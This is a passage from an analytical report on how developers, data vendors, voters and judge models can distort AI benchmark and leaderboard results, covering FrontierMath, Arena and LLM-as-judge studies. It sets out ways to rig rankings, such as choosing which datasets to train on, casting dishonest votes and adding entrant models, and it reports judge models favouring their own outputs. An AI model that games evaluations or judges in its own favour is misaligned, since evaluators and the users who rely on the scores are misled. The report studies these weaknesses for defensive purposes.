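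Branford and Kraft write that such behaviour invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation. They describe the secrecy as mutual, whereas Epoch AI says it asked to disclose the partnership before the benchmark came out. Their verdict also goes further than the evidence. OpenAI had the means to influence its score, and relying parties didn't know this when they read the result, but it is unproven whether OpenAI used those means. Had a relying party known about the access in December 2024, it could reasonably have given the 25% score less weight, but the secrecy took away that choice.

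### Who decides which answers are correct

Epoch AI kept control of FrontierMath's answer key, which turned out to contain many mistakes. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a thorough human review would follow. The corrected benchmark, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 12 in Tier 4, and removed another 12, leaving 338 of the original 350.

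Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a short summary of Epoch AI's findings, reports that scores rose for all models while rankings stayed broadly similar. If that is right, the errors had made models look weaker at mathematics than they were, but had done little to favour any one developer. They look like honest mistakes in very hard problems that few people can check.

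An interested party could still exploit such mistakes if it could see the answer key. Suppose a test has 100 problems, the key is wrong on 40 of them, and models A and B can each solve half of the problems, including half of those with wrong keys. Both score 30%. The developer of A compares its model's answers with the key and reports the 20 errors that lowered its score. If the two models' successes are unrelated, B also solved ten of those 20 problems. After the corrections, A scores 50% and B scores 40%. If a complete review had corrected all 40 errors, both models would have scored 50%.

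Only OpenAI could do this with FrontierMath, because no other developer had the solutions. A review of the whole benchmark by its maker is a good defence, but using AI in the review brings back a weaker form of the same issue. An AI reviewer will presumably find wrong answers most easily on problems it can solve, and correcting those answers raises its own score. People who check the flagged problems can throw out false alarms, but they won't find the errors the AI missed unless they also check the problems it didn't flag.

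### Data companies that rank their customers

Some companies sell training data to AI developers and also publish rankings of those developers' models. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) gives the example of Scale AI, which listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while ranking their models on SEAL, its private leaderboards. A company that does both has a reason to build tests around its customers' strengths. Even if it does not, its training data and its tests may contain similar questions. The same experts may also write training answers and later judge the models, and they may prefer answers in the style they taught.

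Bansal and Maini simulated this last risk with AI models in place of the experts. GPT-4o stood in for one company's staff and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for another's, and each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions. The researchers trained one copy of a Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers and another on Claude's. Both copies then responded to 805 new requests, and GPT-4o and Claude each picked the better response to every request. GPT-4o chose almost evenly, picking the copy trained on its own answers 50.7% of the time, while Claude picked the copy trained on Claude's answers 60.9% of the time. On the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess, the GPT-4o copy led by 7 points when GPT-4o judged and trailed by 81 when Claude did.

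The choice of company changed the winner and moved each copy's win rate by almost 12 points. Bansal and Maini conclude that both judges were biased towards models trained on their own data. The experiment can't quite show that, because it has no neutral judge. If Claude's answers really were better training data, Claude may have judged fairly and all of the bias may have been GPT-4o's. Human experts may also behave differently from AI judges, and Bansal and Maini note that the effect does not appear in the SEAL rankings. Under the reversal test, shared staff would count as influence only if the company would have separated the two jobs had it wanted its customer to lose. Otherwise the bias is a reliability problem.

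Supporters of private tests reply that developers can't train on items they have never seen, and Bansal and Maini accept that this is a real advantage. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite a case from programming contests in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems and none of ten recent ones. They also draw on economic models in which hiding the details of a test can improve behaviour. In one, people who don't know how an examiner will weigh different skills spread their effort over all of them, provided they dislike risk and know their own strengths better than the examiner does.

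Truong and colleagues would keep the test items private but publish the design, which covers what the test should measure and the evidence that it does. The SAT, the American college-entrance exam, roughly follows this pattern, whereas most of SEAL's items and design are private. A public design lets outsiders criticise a test's purpose, but they must still trust whoever holds the items not to have chosen them to benefit a customer. A private test can therefore resist contamination and still be subject to conflicts of interest.

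It also matters who can see a private test's items. FrontierMath was closed to the public and to OpenAI's rivals, but largely open to OpenAI. For comparing developers, that may be worse than full publication, which gives every developer the same chance to practise. Even a test that no developer owns is exposed each time an evaluator runs it on a company's servers, because the evaluator has to send the questions and the company could record them. Keeping a problem secret also doesn't stop a model from finding published work that helps solve it. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known the preprint existed.

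Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) warn in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* that a benchmark's supplier can affect not only scores but also the behaviour of models that developers train to do well on the benchmark.

### How many datasets it takes to reach first place

Many benchmarks combine dozens of datasets, and a developer may need to train on only some of them to take first place. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, study this with social choice theory, the mathematics of voting. They treat each dataset as a voter who ranks the models by their scores on it. Training a model on a dataset is then like bribing that voter to rank the model first. The other models keep their order in that ranking, and the other voters' rankings don't change. The developer pays a fixed price for each voter it bribes and wants to win at the lowest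 total price.

Election researchers call this problem shift bribery, and some of their results apply here. For example, finding the cheapest winning set of datasets is NP-hard when models are ranked by mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats on each dataset, averaged over the datasets. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

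NP-hardness gives little protection here, because it describes the worst cases as problems grow very large, while real benchmarks have a few dozen datasets. Gordienko and colleagues used standard software to compute the exact minimum for more than 4,500 models. When every dataset costs the same, a fast method never needs more than one and a half times the minimum number of datasets, plus one. A dishonest developer can also use any set that makes its model win, even if it isn't the cheapest.

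Under the arithmetic mean, which simply averages the scores, finding the smallest set is easy. Let *m* be the number of datasets, *Δ* the model's distance behind the leader's average, and *G*₁, *G*₂, … the points it could gain on each dataset, with the largest first. The developer needs the smallest *k* for which

*G*₁ + … + *G*ₖ ≥ *m* × *Δ*.

Suppose three models are ranked by their average score on three datasets, and training on a dataset raises a model's score on it to 100. The target model scores 30, 68 and 72, for an average of 56.7. Model A scores 80, 70 and 85, and model B scores 75, 80 and 75. The target's average is 21.7 points behind A's, so it needs 65 more points in total to catch up. Training on the first dataset alone adds 70 points, which is enough to pass A.

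| Model | Average before training | Average after training on dataset 1 | Win rate before training | Win rate after training on dataset 1 | Win rate after training on datasets 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 56.7 | 80.0 | 0% | 33% | 67% |
| A | 78.3 | 78.3 | 83% | 67% | 50% |
| B | 76.7 | 76.7 | 67% | 50% | 33% |

One dataset is enough to move the target from last place to first under the arithmetic mean, but under mean win rate the target stays last with one dataset and needs two to reach first. The arithmetic mean includes the full 70-point gain on the target's worst dataset, while the win rate depends only on how many models the target overtakes there.

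Gordienko and colleagues measured the same difference on two real collections, taking each model in turn as the target. The collections were MMLU, which tests knowledge of 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, which has 24 reasoning tasks. The table gives the number of datasets that the median model would need to reach first place. Under pairwise majority, a winning model must match or beat each rival on at least half of the datasets.

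| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

Having to train on 22 tasks instead of 13 makes cheating more work and probably increases the risk that statistical tests for contamination will expose it. But the median model is far from the top, and a developer with a real chance of first place needs to train on many fewer tasks. On MMLU, 7 of the 22 models could reach first place under the arithmetic mean by training on ten subjects or fewer, and 2 could under mean win rate. Both counts include the model that was already first.

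The analysis assumes that training on a dataset produces a perfect score on it and does no harm elsewhere, which makes cheating look easier than it may be. In practice, leaked data may help only partly and may make a model worse at other tasks, so the true numbers are likely to be higher, although the rules may well rank in the same order. No rule for combining datasets helps when a developer announces a score from one dataset that it can see, as OpenAI did with o3.

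Another weakness of mean win rate is that it depends on which other models take part. In the example before any training, A leads B by 83% to 67%. Suppose B's developer enters two more versions of B, which score one and two points lower than B on every dataset. B beats both everywhere, while A loses to both on the second dataset. B's win rate rises to 83% and A's falls to 75%, so B takes first place without any training, even though the averages of A and B do not change. HELM, the Stanford project whose MMLU results Gordienko and colleagues used, chose the arithmetic mean for a new benchmark in 2025, partly because win rates depend on the set of models compared.

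## Influence over leaderboards built from public votes

Rankings built from public votes, like rankings by mean win rate, can change when a developer enters more models. The best-known ranking built from public votes is Arena, which began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was called LMArena until January 2026.

A visitor to Arena types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site then reveals the models' names, and only votes cast before the reveal count towards the ranking. Arena fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes and reports each model's strength on an Elo-style scale. A model that leads another by 100 points on this scale should win 64% of the votes between them, and one that leads by 10 points should win 51%.

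### Why an extra model can change the winner

Suppose seven people compare models A and B, and four prefer B. A third model, C, then joins. The three who preferred A rank the models A, C, B, and the four who preferred B rank them B, A, C, so nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

The Borda count, a voting rule, gives a model one point for every rival a voter ranks below it. With three models, first place is worth 2 points, second place 1 and third place 0.

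| Model | Points from the three voters | Points from the four voters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 3 |

A now leads 10 to 8, even though most voters still prefer B to A. A gains because all seven voters place it above C, while only four place B above C.

A Bradley-Terry ranking behaves in the same way. If all seven people vote on every pair, a model's Borda points are simply the votes it wins. The best-fitting strengths are those at which each model's predicted wins match its actual wins:

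wins of *i* = the sum over all rivals *j* of *n* × *s*(*i*) / (*s*(*i*) + *s*(*j*)),

where *n* is the number of votes on each pair. When *n* is the same for every pair, a stronger model always has more predicted wins, so the models finish in the order of their total wins, as they do under the Borda count. In the example, the fitted strengths imply that A should beat B in 61% of votes, although B won 57% of their direct comparisons.

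Arena collects more votes on some pairs of models than on others, so its ranking may not exactly match a Borda count. But in *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) cite a more general result that links the two methods, and they suspected that Arena-style rankings would share the Borda count's known weaknesses.

One of these weaknesses is that dishonest votes about other models can help a favourite. Suppose model A's three supporters think B is better than C. If they vote honestly, B beats A by 11 points to 10. If two of them vote for C over B, B drops to 9 points and A wins, even though neither changed vote involved A.

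### How far manipulation could move a model

Fleisig and colleagues tested these weaknesses on a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. They simulated up to 10,000 extra votes or prompts, or up to ten extra models, and recorded how many places each model could rise.

| Manipulation | How it helps the favoured model | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Dishonest votes raise the model or lower its rivals | 20 places |
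| Prompts | More of the comparisons cover subjects or languages in which the model does well | 15 places |
| Added models | Extra entrants lose to the model but do better against its rivals | 15 places |
| Prompts and added models together | Both effects add up | 45 places |

Most models moved much less than these maximums. Added models usually raised a favourite by one to seven places, and only nine of the 55 models rose more than ten places when the researchers combined added models with prompts. Dishonest voting raised 23 models by more than ten places. Models just below a cluster of slightly stronger ones were the easiest to move by voting or by adding models, since a small gain in score took them past several others. A rise of two or three places typically required fewer than 2,000 dishonest votes.

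Dishonest voting works best when the voter knows which model wrote each answer. Fleisig and colleagues tried to identify one model's answers in a sample where that model had written a quarter of the answers. Their most confident guesses were right more than 80% of the time for most models with public weights, and about 40% to 50% of the time for three OpenAI models. The simulated gains assume that the voter always identifies the model correctly, so real gains would probably be smaller.

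Influence through prompts is harder to recognise because every vote can be honest. For example, a fan might ask questions in Hungarian because a favourite model is unusually good at it. This influences the result even if the fan always picks the better answer, and the fan's votes may look exactly like those of a Hungarian speaker who is using Arena as intended.

These results come from simulations on past data and don't show that anyone has manipulated Arena. Fleisig and colleagues did not try to change models' rankings on the live site, for ethical reasons. They found that the number of manipulated votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes, so the 2,000 votes in the simulation would become about 100,000 on Arena's main text leaderboard, which has over 5 million votes. Smaller leaderboards, such as those for code and search, have about as many votes as the data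 in the study and are easier to manipulate.

Adding models would also be harder in practice than in the simulation. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, admits only models that come from their own developers and are generally available to the public. This should keep out copies of other companies' models, but a developer could still release several similar models of its own.

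A model's rank depends partly on which other models are on the leaderboard, even when nobody is trying to influence it. When Fleisig and colleagues removed one family of models from the data, such as all the Claude models, some of the remaining models moved by one to four places relative to each other. Having fewer votes caused part of this change, but removing some families changed the rankings more than removing the same number of votes at random could. A difference of a few places on such a leaderboard may therefore be weak evidence of which model people prefer.

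### Proposed defences

To limit the effect of added models, Fleisig and colleagues propose a variant of the Borda count that gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third, so that the order of models near the bottom matters less. In the seven-voter example, adding C would then leave A and B tied at 5 points each, so B would still lose its lead but A would not win.

Arena's visitors don't rank every model, so the researchers adapted the idea by giving more weight to wins by models with strong overall records. Their preferred version reduced the largest rise caused by adding models from 15 places to 8, and kept about 97% of model pairs in their original order. The average rise, however, increased slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. The researchers chose the strength of the adjustment by trying several on the same data, so it may work less well on other data. They did not test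 it against dishonest votes or chosen prompts.

Elections in two Pacific countries offer some support for the idea. Kiribati has used the ordinary Borda count, and Nauru uses the variant with fractions. Studies cited by Fleisig and colleagues found that strategic voting and adding extra candidates worked in Kiribati but seemed far less effective in Nauru.

A leaderboard could reduce the influence of voters' choice of prompts by sorting prompts into groups and giving each group equal weight, so that many questions in one language would count no more than a few. But someone must choose the groups, and that choice can also change the ranking. Fleisig and colleagues suggest countering dishonest votes with verified accounts, checks for suspicious voting patterns, and limits on how many comparisons a person can view without voting.

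### The dispute over Arena's own rules

Voters can manipulate even an impartial leaderboard, but Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena's own rules favoured a few large developers. Their data covered about 2 million votes and 243 models from 42 developers, from January 2024 to April 2025. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters models on Arena. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that Arena showed a Cohere model less often than its commercial rivals.

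"The Leaderboard Illusion" is best known for finding that Meta tested 27 private versions of its models on Arena before it released Llama 4. Meta tested another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for models that can read images. A developer could see how its private versions scored and release the one it preferred, while the other scores stayed private.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed several of the claims and promised some changes.

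| Finding | Arena's reply | Arena's rules since |
|---|---|---|
| A few developers tested many private versions | Any developer may do this if there is capacity, under a policy public since March 2024 | The policy explicitly allows several versions, with no fixed cap and no duty to publish every score |
| Choosing the best version inflates its score | The effect is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and fades as new votes arrive | Scores from private tests carry a "preliminary" label until enough new votes arrive after release |
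| Two identical copies of a model scored 1,052 and 1,069 | The margins of error overlap | No specific change |
| One Google or OpenAI model could appear in 34% of a day's comparisons, while Reka's peak was 3.3% | Arena shows the best models more often to improve the experience for users | Public models typically have an equal chance of appearing, with some adjustments |
| Training on Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate on a related test | That test uses a judge model and has no human votes | Arena still shares conversation data when it tests unreleased models |
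| Arena stopped showing 205 models without notice | It would clearly mark retired models | Arena keeps a public list of retired models |

Arena is right that the gain from private testing is less certain than *The Leaderboard Illusion* suggests. In one place, the paper gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and in another, about 50 points from testing 20. The simulated gain depends on how much the versions differ in quality, which the researchers had to assume. Arena's own figure of 11 points is close to what chance alone would produce. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard deviation of roughly 6 points, so the best of 50 identical versions would score about 14 points too high on average.

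Arena is also right that the two identical copies differed by no more than chance would allow. But this doesn't answer the objection to selective reporting, because four other models ranked between the copies, so luck alone could move a model several places.

New votes eventually remove this kind of inflation, so the "preliminary" label is a reasonable remedy. The label helps least at launch, when the press and customers are probably paying most attention. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every private score permanently and to limit how many versions a developer can test at once, perhaps to three, but Arena has done neither.

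Arena argues that any lasting gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best version is good. This argument is persuasive if people can then use the version that Arena tested. But Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick customised to appeal to human voters. More votes would only have measured that version more accurately. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer and that Arena would also add the publicly released version. Developers that offer a model on Arena before release must now confirm in writing that it is identical to the one they will release.

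It is less clear whether every developer had the same opportunity to test privately. An older version of LMArena's rules, the *Chatbot Arena Policy*, let developers test unreleased models anonymously. But in its reply, Arena promised to state explicitly that developers could test several versions, which suggests that the earlier rules had not made this clear. Arena also said that it had tested nine unreleased Cohere models since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues say that Cohere's private tests on the main leaderboard were part of their own study and that Cohere had run none before. Cohere's tests are therefore poor evidence that smaller developers generally knew about the option.

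The two sides' estimates of open models' share of the data are similar when they define "open" the same way. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% because it left out models such as Llama and Gemma, whose weights are public but whose training data and code may not be. With those models included, the share is 38.6% by Singh and colleagues' estimates and 40.9% by Arena's. OpenAI and Google still had about 20% each.

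The benefit of this data to a developer remains uncertain. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a 500-prompt test that uses a judge model instead of voters. The researchers point out that ArenaHard scores correlate closely with Arena's. The two therefore rank existing models similarly, but training on Arena data might still improve a model's ratings from the judge more than its ratings from people.

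Arena has since changed how it chooses which models to show. Under the policy LMArena (2025) published in September, models with high or uncertain scores appeared more often. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) described each model's chances of appearing as typically equal, with exceptions such as showing new and leading models more often. Arena says it reweights votes so that uneven exposure doesn't bias the scores. But a developer whose models appear more often also receives more conversations to learn from, and reweighting can't remove that advantage.

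Retiring models can distort the ranking as well as the supply of data. The Bradley-Terry method requires a chain of comparisons that links every model to every other. If Arena stops showing a model, its score depends on old votes comparing it with the models shown at the time, and visitors may since have started asking different kinds of questions. Singh and colleagues found that 64% of the models retired without notice were open. The public list shows which models have been retired, but Arena has not adopted Singh and colleagues' proposal to retire equal shares of open and commercial models.

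According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena also began removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns in September 2025. In May 2026, it started counting some votes that visitors cast partway through an ordinary chat. It found that these votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same developer as the earlier replies. Arena now corrects for both biases, which make the votes less reliable but are not a form of third-party influence.

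### When ranked developers are also customers

Arena now sells services to the developers whose models it ranks. In September 2025, it launched AI Evaluations, which gives AI developers and other businesses detailed results based on its users' feedback. In a press release, LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the organisations it works with, but didn't disclose how much each one pays. Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, announced in June that annualised revenue had passed $100 million (*$100M in eight months*). Customers pay for what they use, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), so a developer unhappy with its rank could presumably cut its spending quickly.

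This doesn't show that a developer can buy a higher rank. *The Leaderboard Illusion* came out before AI Evaluations existed, so the practices it criticises can't have been favours to buyers of that service. If Arena's customers ranked higher than other developers, that wouldn't prove much either, because the companies with the strongest models are also likely to have the most money to spend on testing.

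Arena also has a commercial reason to be fair. *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, an investment analysis by Sacra, describes public trust in Arena's methods as its core asset, which even the appearance of bias could damage. This is a strong reason to avoid open favouritism but a weaker safeguard against small favours that outsiders would struggle to detect.

Arena has a financial interest in keeping some of the ranked developers happy, so its discretionary choices deserve outside checks. Arena decides which votes to filter out, when to retire a model, and when to depart from equal exposure. A useful check would compare how Arena treats customers and non-customers whose models have similar scores. Outsiders can check only part of this today. Arena publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its votes, but the votes it withholds could conceal favourable treatment, and outsiders can't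 compare customers with non-customers without a full list of customers.

Paying Arena could also help a developer without Arena favouring its customers. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that customers receive samples of the feedback behind their results. A developer could use these to learn what Arena's voters like and train its next model accordingly. If other users like the same things, the higher rank reflects a better model. Otherwise, the rank will overstate how good the model is for them, even if Arena counts every vote correctly.

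Arena also has its own product to promote, Max, which passes each request to one of several models. Arena advertises Max by its performance in Agent Arena, a leaderboard that Arena runs. Because Arena is both the evaluator and the seller, a buyer would need a test by someone else to check that claim.

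## Influence through the choice of judge model

A leaderboard like Arena needs a large crowd of voters, and many organisations use a judge model instead because it costs far less. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that two judge models scored 2,000 answers for $78, and estimates that human scorers would have cost at least $5,000.

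An outside party may choose which model acts as the judge, what instructions and rating scale it receives, or what data its supplier trains it on. A developer that publishes its own results usually makes the first two choices, and if it also built the judge, it makes the third. Any of these choices is influence if the party would have chosen differently had it wanted the opposite result. People who didn't choose the judge can also raise an answer's score by adding text that sways the judge.

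### Which errors change a ranking

Suppose the answers of models A, B and C deserve average scores of 7.0, 6.8 and 6.5 out of 10, and the same judge scores all three.

| Judge | A | B | C | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 7.0 | 6.8 | 6.5 | A |
| Adds 0.8 points to every model | 7.8 | 7.6 | 7.3 | A |
| Adds 0.4 points to B only | 7.0 | 7.2 | 6.5 | B |

A lenient judge that raises every model's score by the same amount does not change their ranking. The leniency matters when a relying party compares a score with a pass mark, or with a rival's score from another judge.

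Random error can also change the order, but this becomes less likely as the test gets longer. If a judge's errors on single answers are independent and have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, B will beat A about 17% of the time on a test of 100 answers, and almost never on a test of 2,500. Of these errors, only bias towards a particular model changes the order regardless of the test's length.

*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) measured how large these errors are in practice. Five models answered the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, and then each model scored all the answers from 1 to 10.

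| Model | Qwen as judge | Llama as judge | GPT as judge | Gemini as judge | Claude as judge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.02 | 8.98 | 8.20 | 9.88 | 8.68 | 8.75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.91 | 8.81 | 8.67 | 9.71 | 8.49 | 8.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.96 | 9.06 | 7.91 | 9.62 | 8.52 | 8.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 | 8.58 | 7.26 | 7.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 8.39 | 6.09 | 7.16 | 5.99 | 7.13 |

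The top-ranked model is Gemini, GPT or Claude, depending on the judge. Qwen ranks last on average but ties for first when it judges itself.

The researchers split the variance of a model's benchmark score into four parts:

Var(score) = *V*(item)/*n* + *V*(answer)/(*nm*) + *V*(residual)/(*nmk*) + (*V*(judge)/*k*) × (*K* − *k*)/(*K* − 1),

where *n* is the number of questions, *m* the number of answers to each question, *k* the number of judges used and *K* the number available. *V*(item) comes from differences between questions, *V*(answer) from differences between a model's repeated answers, and *V*(residual) from remaining noise. *V*(judge) measures how far the judges' average scores for that model lie from the panel's average. It is the only part that more questions cannot reduce. With one answer per question and one judge, GPT-5.2's score has a judge variance of 0.339, while the other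 three parts add up to only 0.016. The judge's share was above 94% for all five models.

That figure overstates how much the judges disagree about the ranking. Based on the averages in the table, about 60% of the judge variance comes from judges being lenient or strict towards all five models alike, which wouldn't change the ranking. This is clearer on MindEval, a test of mental-health conversations, where the choice of judge again caused most of the variance in scores, yet four of the five judges ranked the models identically.

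A relying party can't easily correct for a judge's leniency by measuring it once. Gemini was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench and one of the harshest on MindEval.

### What happened when researchers swapped the judge

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) compares judge models with human voters on the same answers. Han and Kim took 4,000 comparisons between nine AI systems from a public set of Arena votes, each voted on by one person, and gave them to five judge models. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders, and its verdict counted as a tie unless it picked the same system both times. Han and Kim fixed their predictions and analysis before collecting the verdicts.

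As expected, the judges disagreed with people on many individual comparisons. The median Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.22. But the judges' rankings of the systems were less similar to the human ranking than expected, with a median Kendall's tau of 0.67 instead of the predicted value above 0.8.

The table also shows how the judges did on the 23 pairs of systems for which the human votes had a statistically significant winner.

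| Judge | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order as the human ranking, out of 36 | Significant winners the judge found, out of 23 | Winners that matched the human votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 34 | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 34 | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 30 | 17 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 30 | 19 | 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 21 | 14 | 7 |
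| Majority of all five | 0.78 | 32 | 21 | 20 |

A random ranking would agree with the human one on about 18 of the 36 pairs, so Luna's was only slightly better than chance. The choice of judge could matter a good deal for individual systems. Human votes put Claude Opus 4 seventh, while Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 put it fourth. All the judging cost about $157, so a developer could easily try several judges and publish the results of the one that favoured its model.

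A common check is to repeat an evaluation with a judge from another company and keep only the results on which both judges agree. Han and Kim tested this with Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite. On average, 80% of the chosen winners were correct with one judge and 90% with two. The whole gain came from filtering out Luna's mistakes. Haiku and Flash-Lite were each right on 22 of 23 pairs and made the same mistake on the other, so requiring them to agree removed no mistakes. When either was combined with Luna, the two judges agreed on a winner for only 8 of the 23 pairs (35% coverage), and 7 of those winners were correct. Without human votes, someone who saw two judges agree couldn't tell whether requiring agreement had filtered out mistakes or added nothing.

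Collecting more verdicts from the same judge wasn't a reliable remedy either. For Haiku and Flash-Lite, 25 verdicts per pair were enough to recover the human result on 22 of 23 pairs. But even with up to 100 verdicts per pair, Opus failed to recover it reliably on 8 pairs and Luna on 16. These failures are consistent with a lasting bias, because random error would shrink as verdicts were added.

The study covered only nine systems, so random disagreement with voters could have produced each judge's rank correlation. The benefit of a second judge depends entirely on Luna, whose poor results may reflect that it ran with its reasoning turned off. Han and Kim also dropped a planned sixth judge after seeing the results of the three Claude judges, though they say the reason was logistical. A vote on Arena records which answer one visitor liked, and that may not be the more correct answer. The larger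 Claude models may have matched voters less well because they gave more weight to accuracy, but the data can't show this.

### Instructions and rating scales

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) varied the instructions and scale as well as the model. In one task, ten judge models were given the correct answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam and marked 600 responses as correct or incorrect. They were right 96.5% of the time on average, but they made different kinds of mistakes. Leniency, defined as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepts a wrong answer, was 41.1% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 97.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

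The effect on a published score is much smaller, because errors were rare. On these 600 answers, Gemini's mistakes would raise the tested model's score by about 5.6 points and Terra's would lower it by about 0.8, so switching the judge would move the score by roughly 6.4 points. That is still enough to matter to a developer comparing its score with a rival's score from a different judge.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, so Gemini 3.7 Flash may have been lenient partly because the two models are related. The researchers also labeled most answers by the judges' own majority verdict, so some apparent errors could be cases where the majority was wrong.

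Longer instructions made judges stricter. Average leniency fell from 81.3% with a minimal prompt to 52.4% with a detailed one, which would lower the tested model's score by about 2 points. Reducing the judges' reasoning effort barely changed their leniency or accuracy.

In another task, judges rated how toxic sentences were, and the choice of rating scale made a large difference. After the researchers converted all the scales to a range of 1 to 7, ratings given on a scale from −3 to 3 averaged 0.31 points above those of human raters. The researchers suggest that judges treat the midpoint, zero, as "neutral". For one combination of judge and prompt, changing only the scale moved the average rating by 0.93 points. A developer that wanted its model to look less toxic could avoid the −3 to 3 scale, and few readers would notice.

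### Whether judges favour their own answers

Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to favour its own outputs beyond what their quality warrants. It gives a developer a reason to use its own model as the judge. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 were better than chance at telling their own writing from that of people and other models. When models were trained to get better at this, their self-preference grew in proportion.

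In *Self-Preference of AI Judges* (2026), Arena found that judge models chose their own responses 70% more often than its human voters chose them. If people picked a model's answers 40% of the time, the model would pick them 68% of the time. Han and Kim report that the analysis covered twelve judges and 1,460 comparisons, and that most judges also favoured other models by the same developer.

A judge that rates its own answers higher than human voters do may be right, so the gap doesn't prove bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) notes that most earlier studies used subjective tasks, which makes it hard to tell bias from real quality. One way to separate the two is to use questions with checkable answers. Another, used in *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), is to compare the judge's scores for its own answers with "gold"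 verdicts that stand in for their true quality. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) warns that models and people may use a rating scale differently, so a difference between their scores isn't necessarily self-preference.

With reliable verdicts, the excess of a judge's votes for itself has two parts:

excess = (1 − *a*) × *u* − *a* × (1 − *r*),

where *a* is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is better, *u* is how often it votes for its own answer when that answer is worse, and *r* is how often it does so when its answer is better. Suppose *a* is 80%, *u* is 50% and *r* is 95%. The judge votes for itself 86% of the time and deserves to win 80% of the time. The excess of 6 points consists of 10 points of undeserved votes minus 4 points of deserved votes that it failed to give itself.

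Even *u* can be misleading. A judge that gave a wrong answer probably found the question hard, so it may also struggle to recognise the right answer. If it guessed, it would vote for its own wrong answer half the time without any self-preference.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. When the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior, they replaced it with another model's wrong or inferior answer and asked the judge to compare that with the same better answer. They counted only the difference between the judge's support for its own bad answer and for the other model's as self-preference.

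They applied this control to four earlier experiments, with 16 models and more than 37,000 comparisons. Only 51% of the initial findings remained statistically significant, and on average 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. The results varied a lot between models and tasks.

| Judge and task | Support for its own inferior answer | Excess over the control |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, mathematics | 28.3% | −2.1 points |
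| Qwen2.5 72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, multiple-choice knowledge questions | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

On the mathematics problems, the effect was significant for only two of eleven judges, but the samples were small, with 20 wrong answers for Qwen2.5 72B. The effect remained significant for seven of the same eleven judges on multiple-choice questions, so it can persist even when answers are checkable. Most of the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for newer judges.

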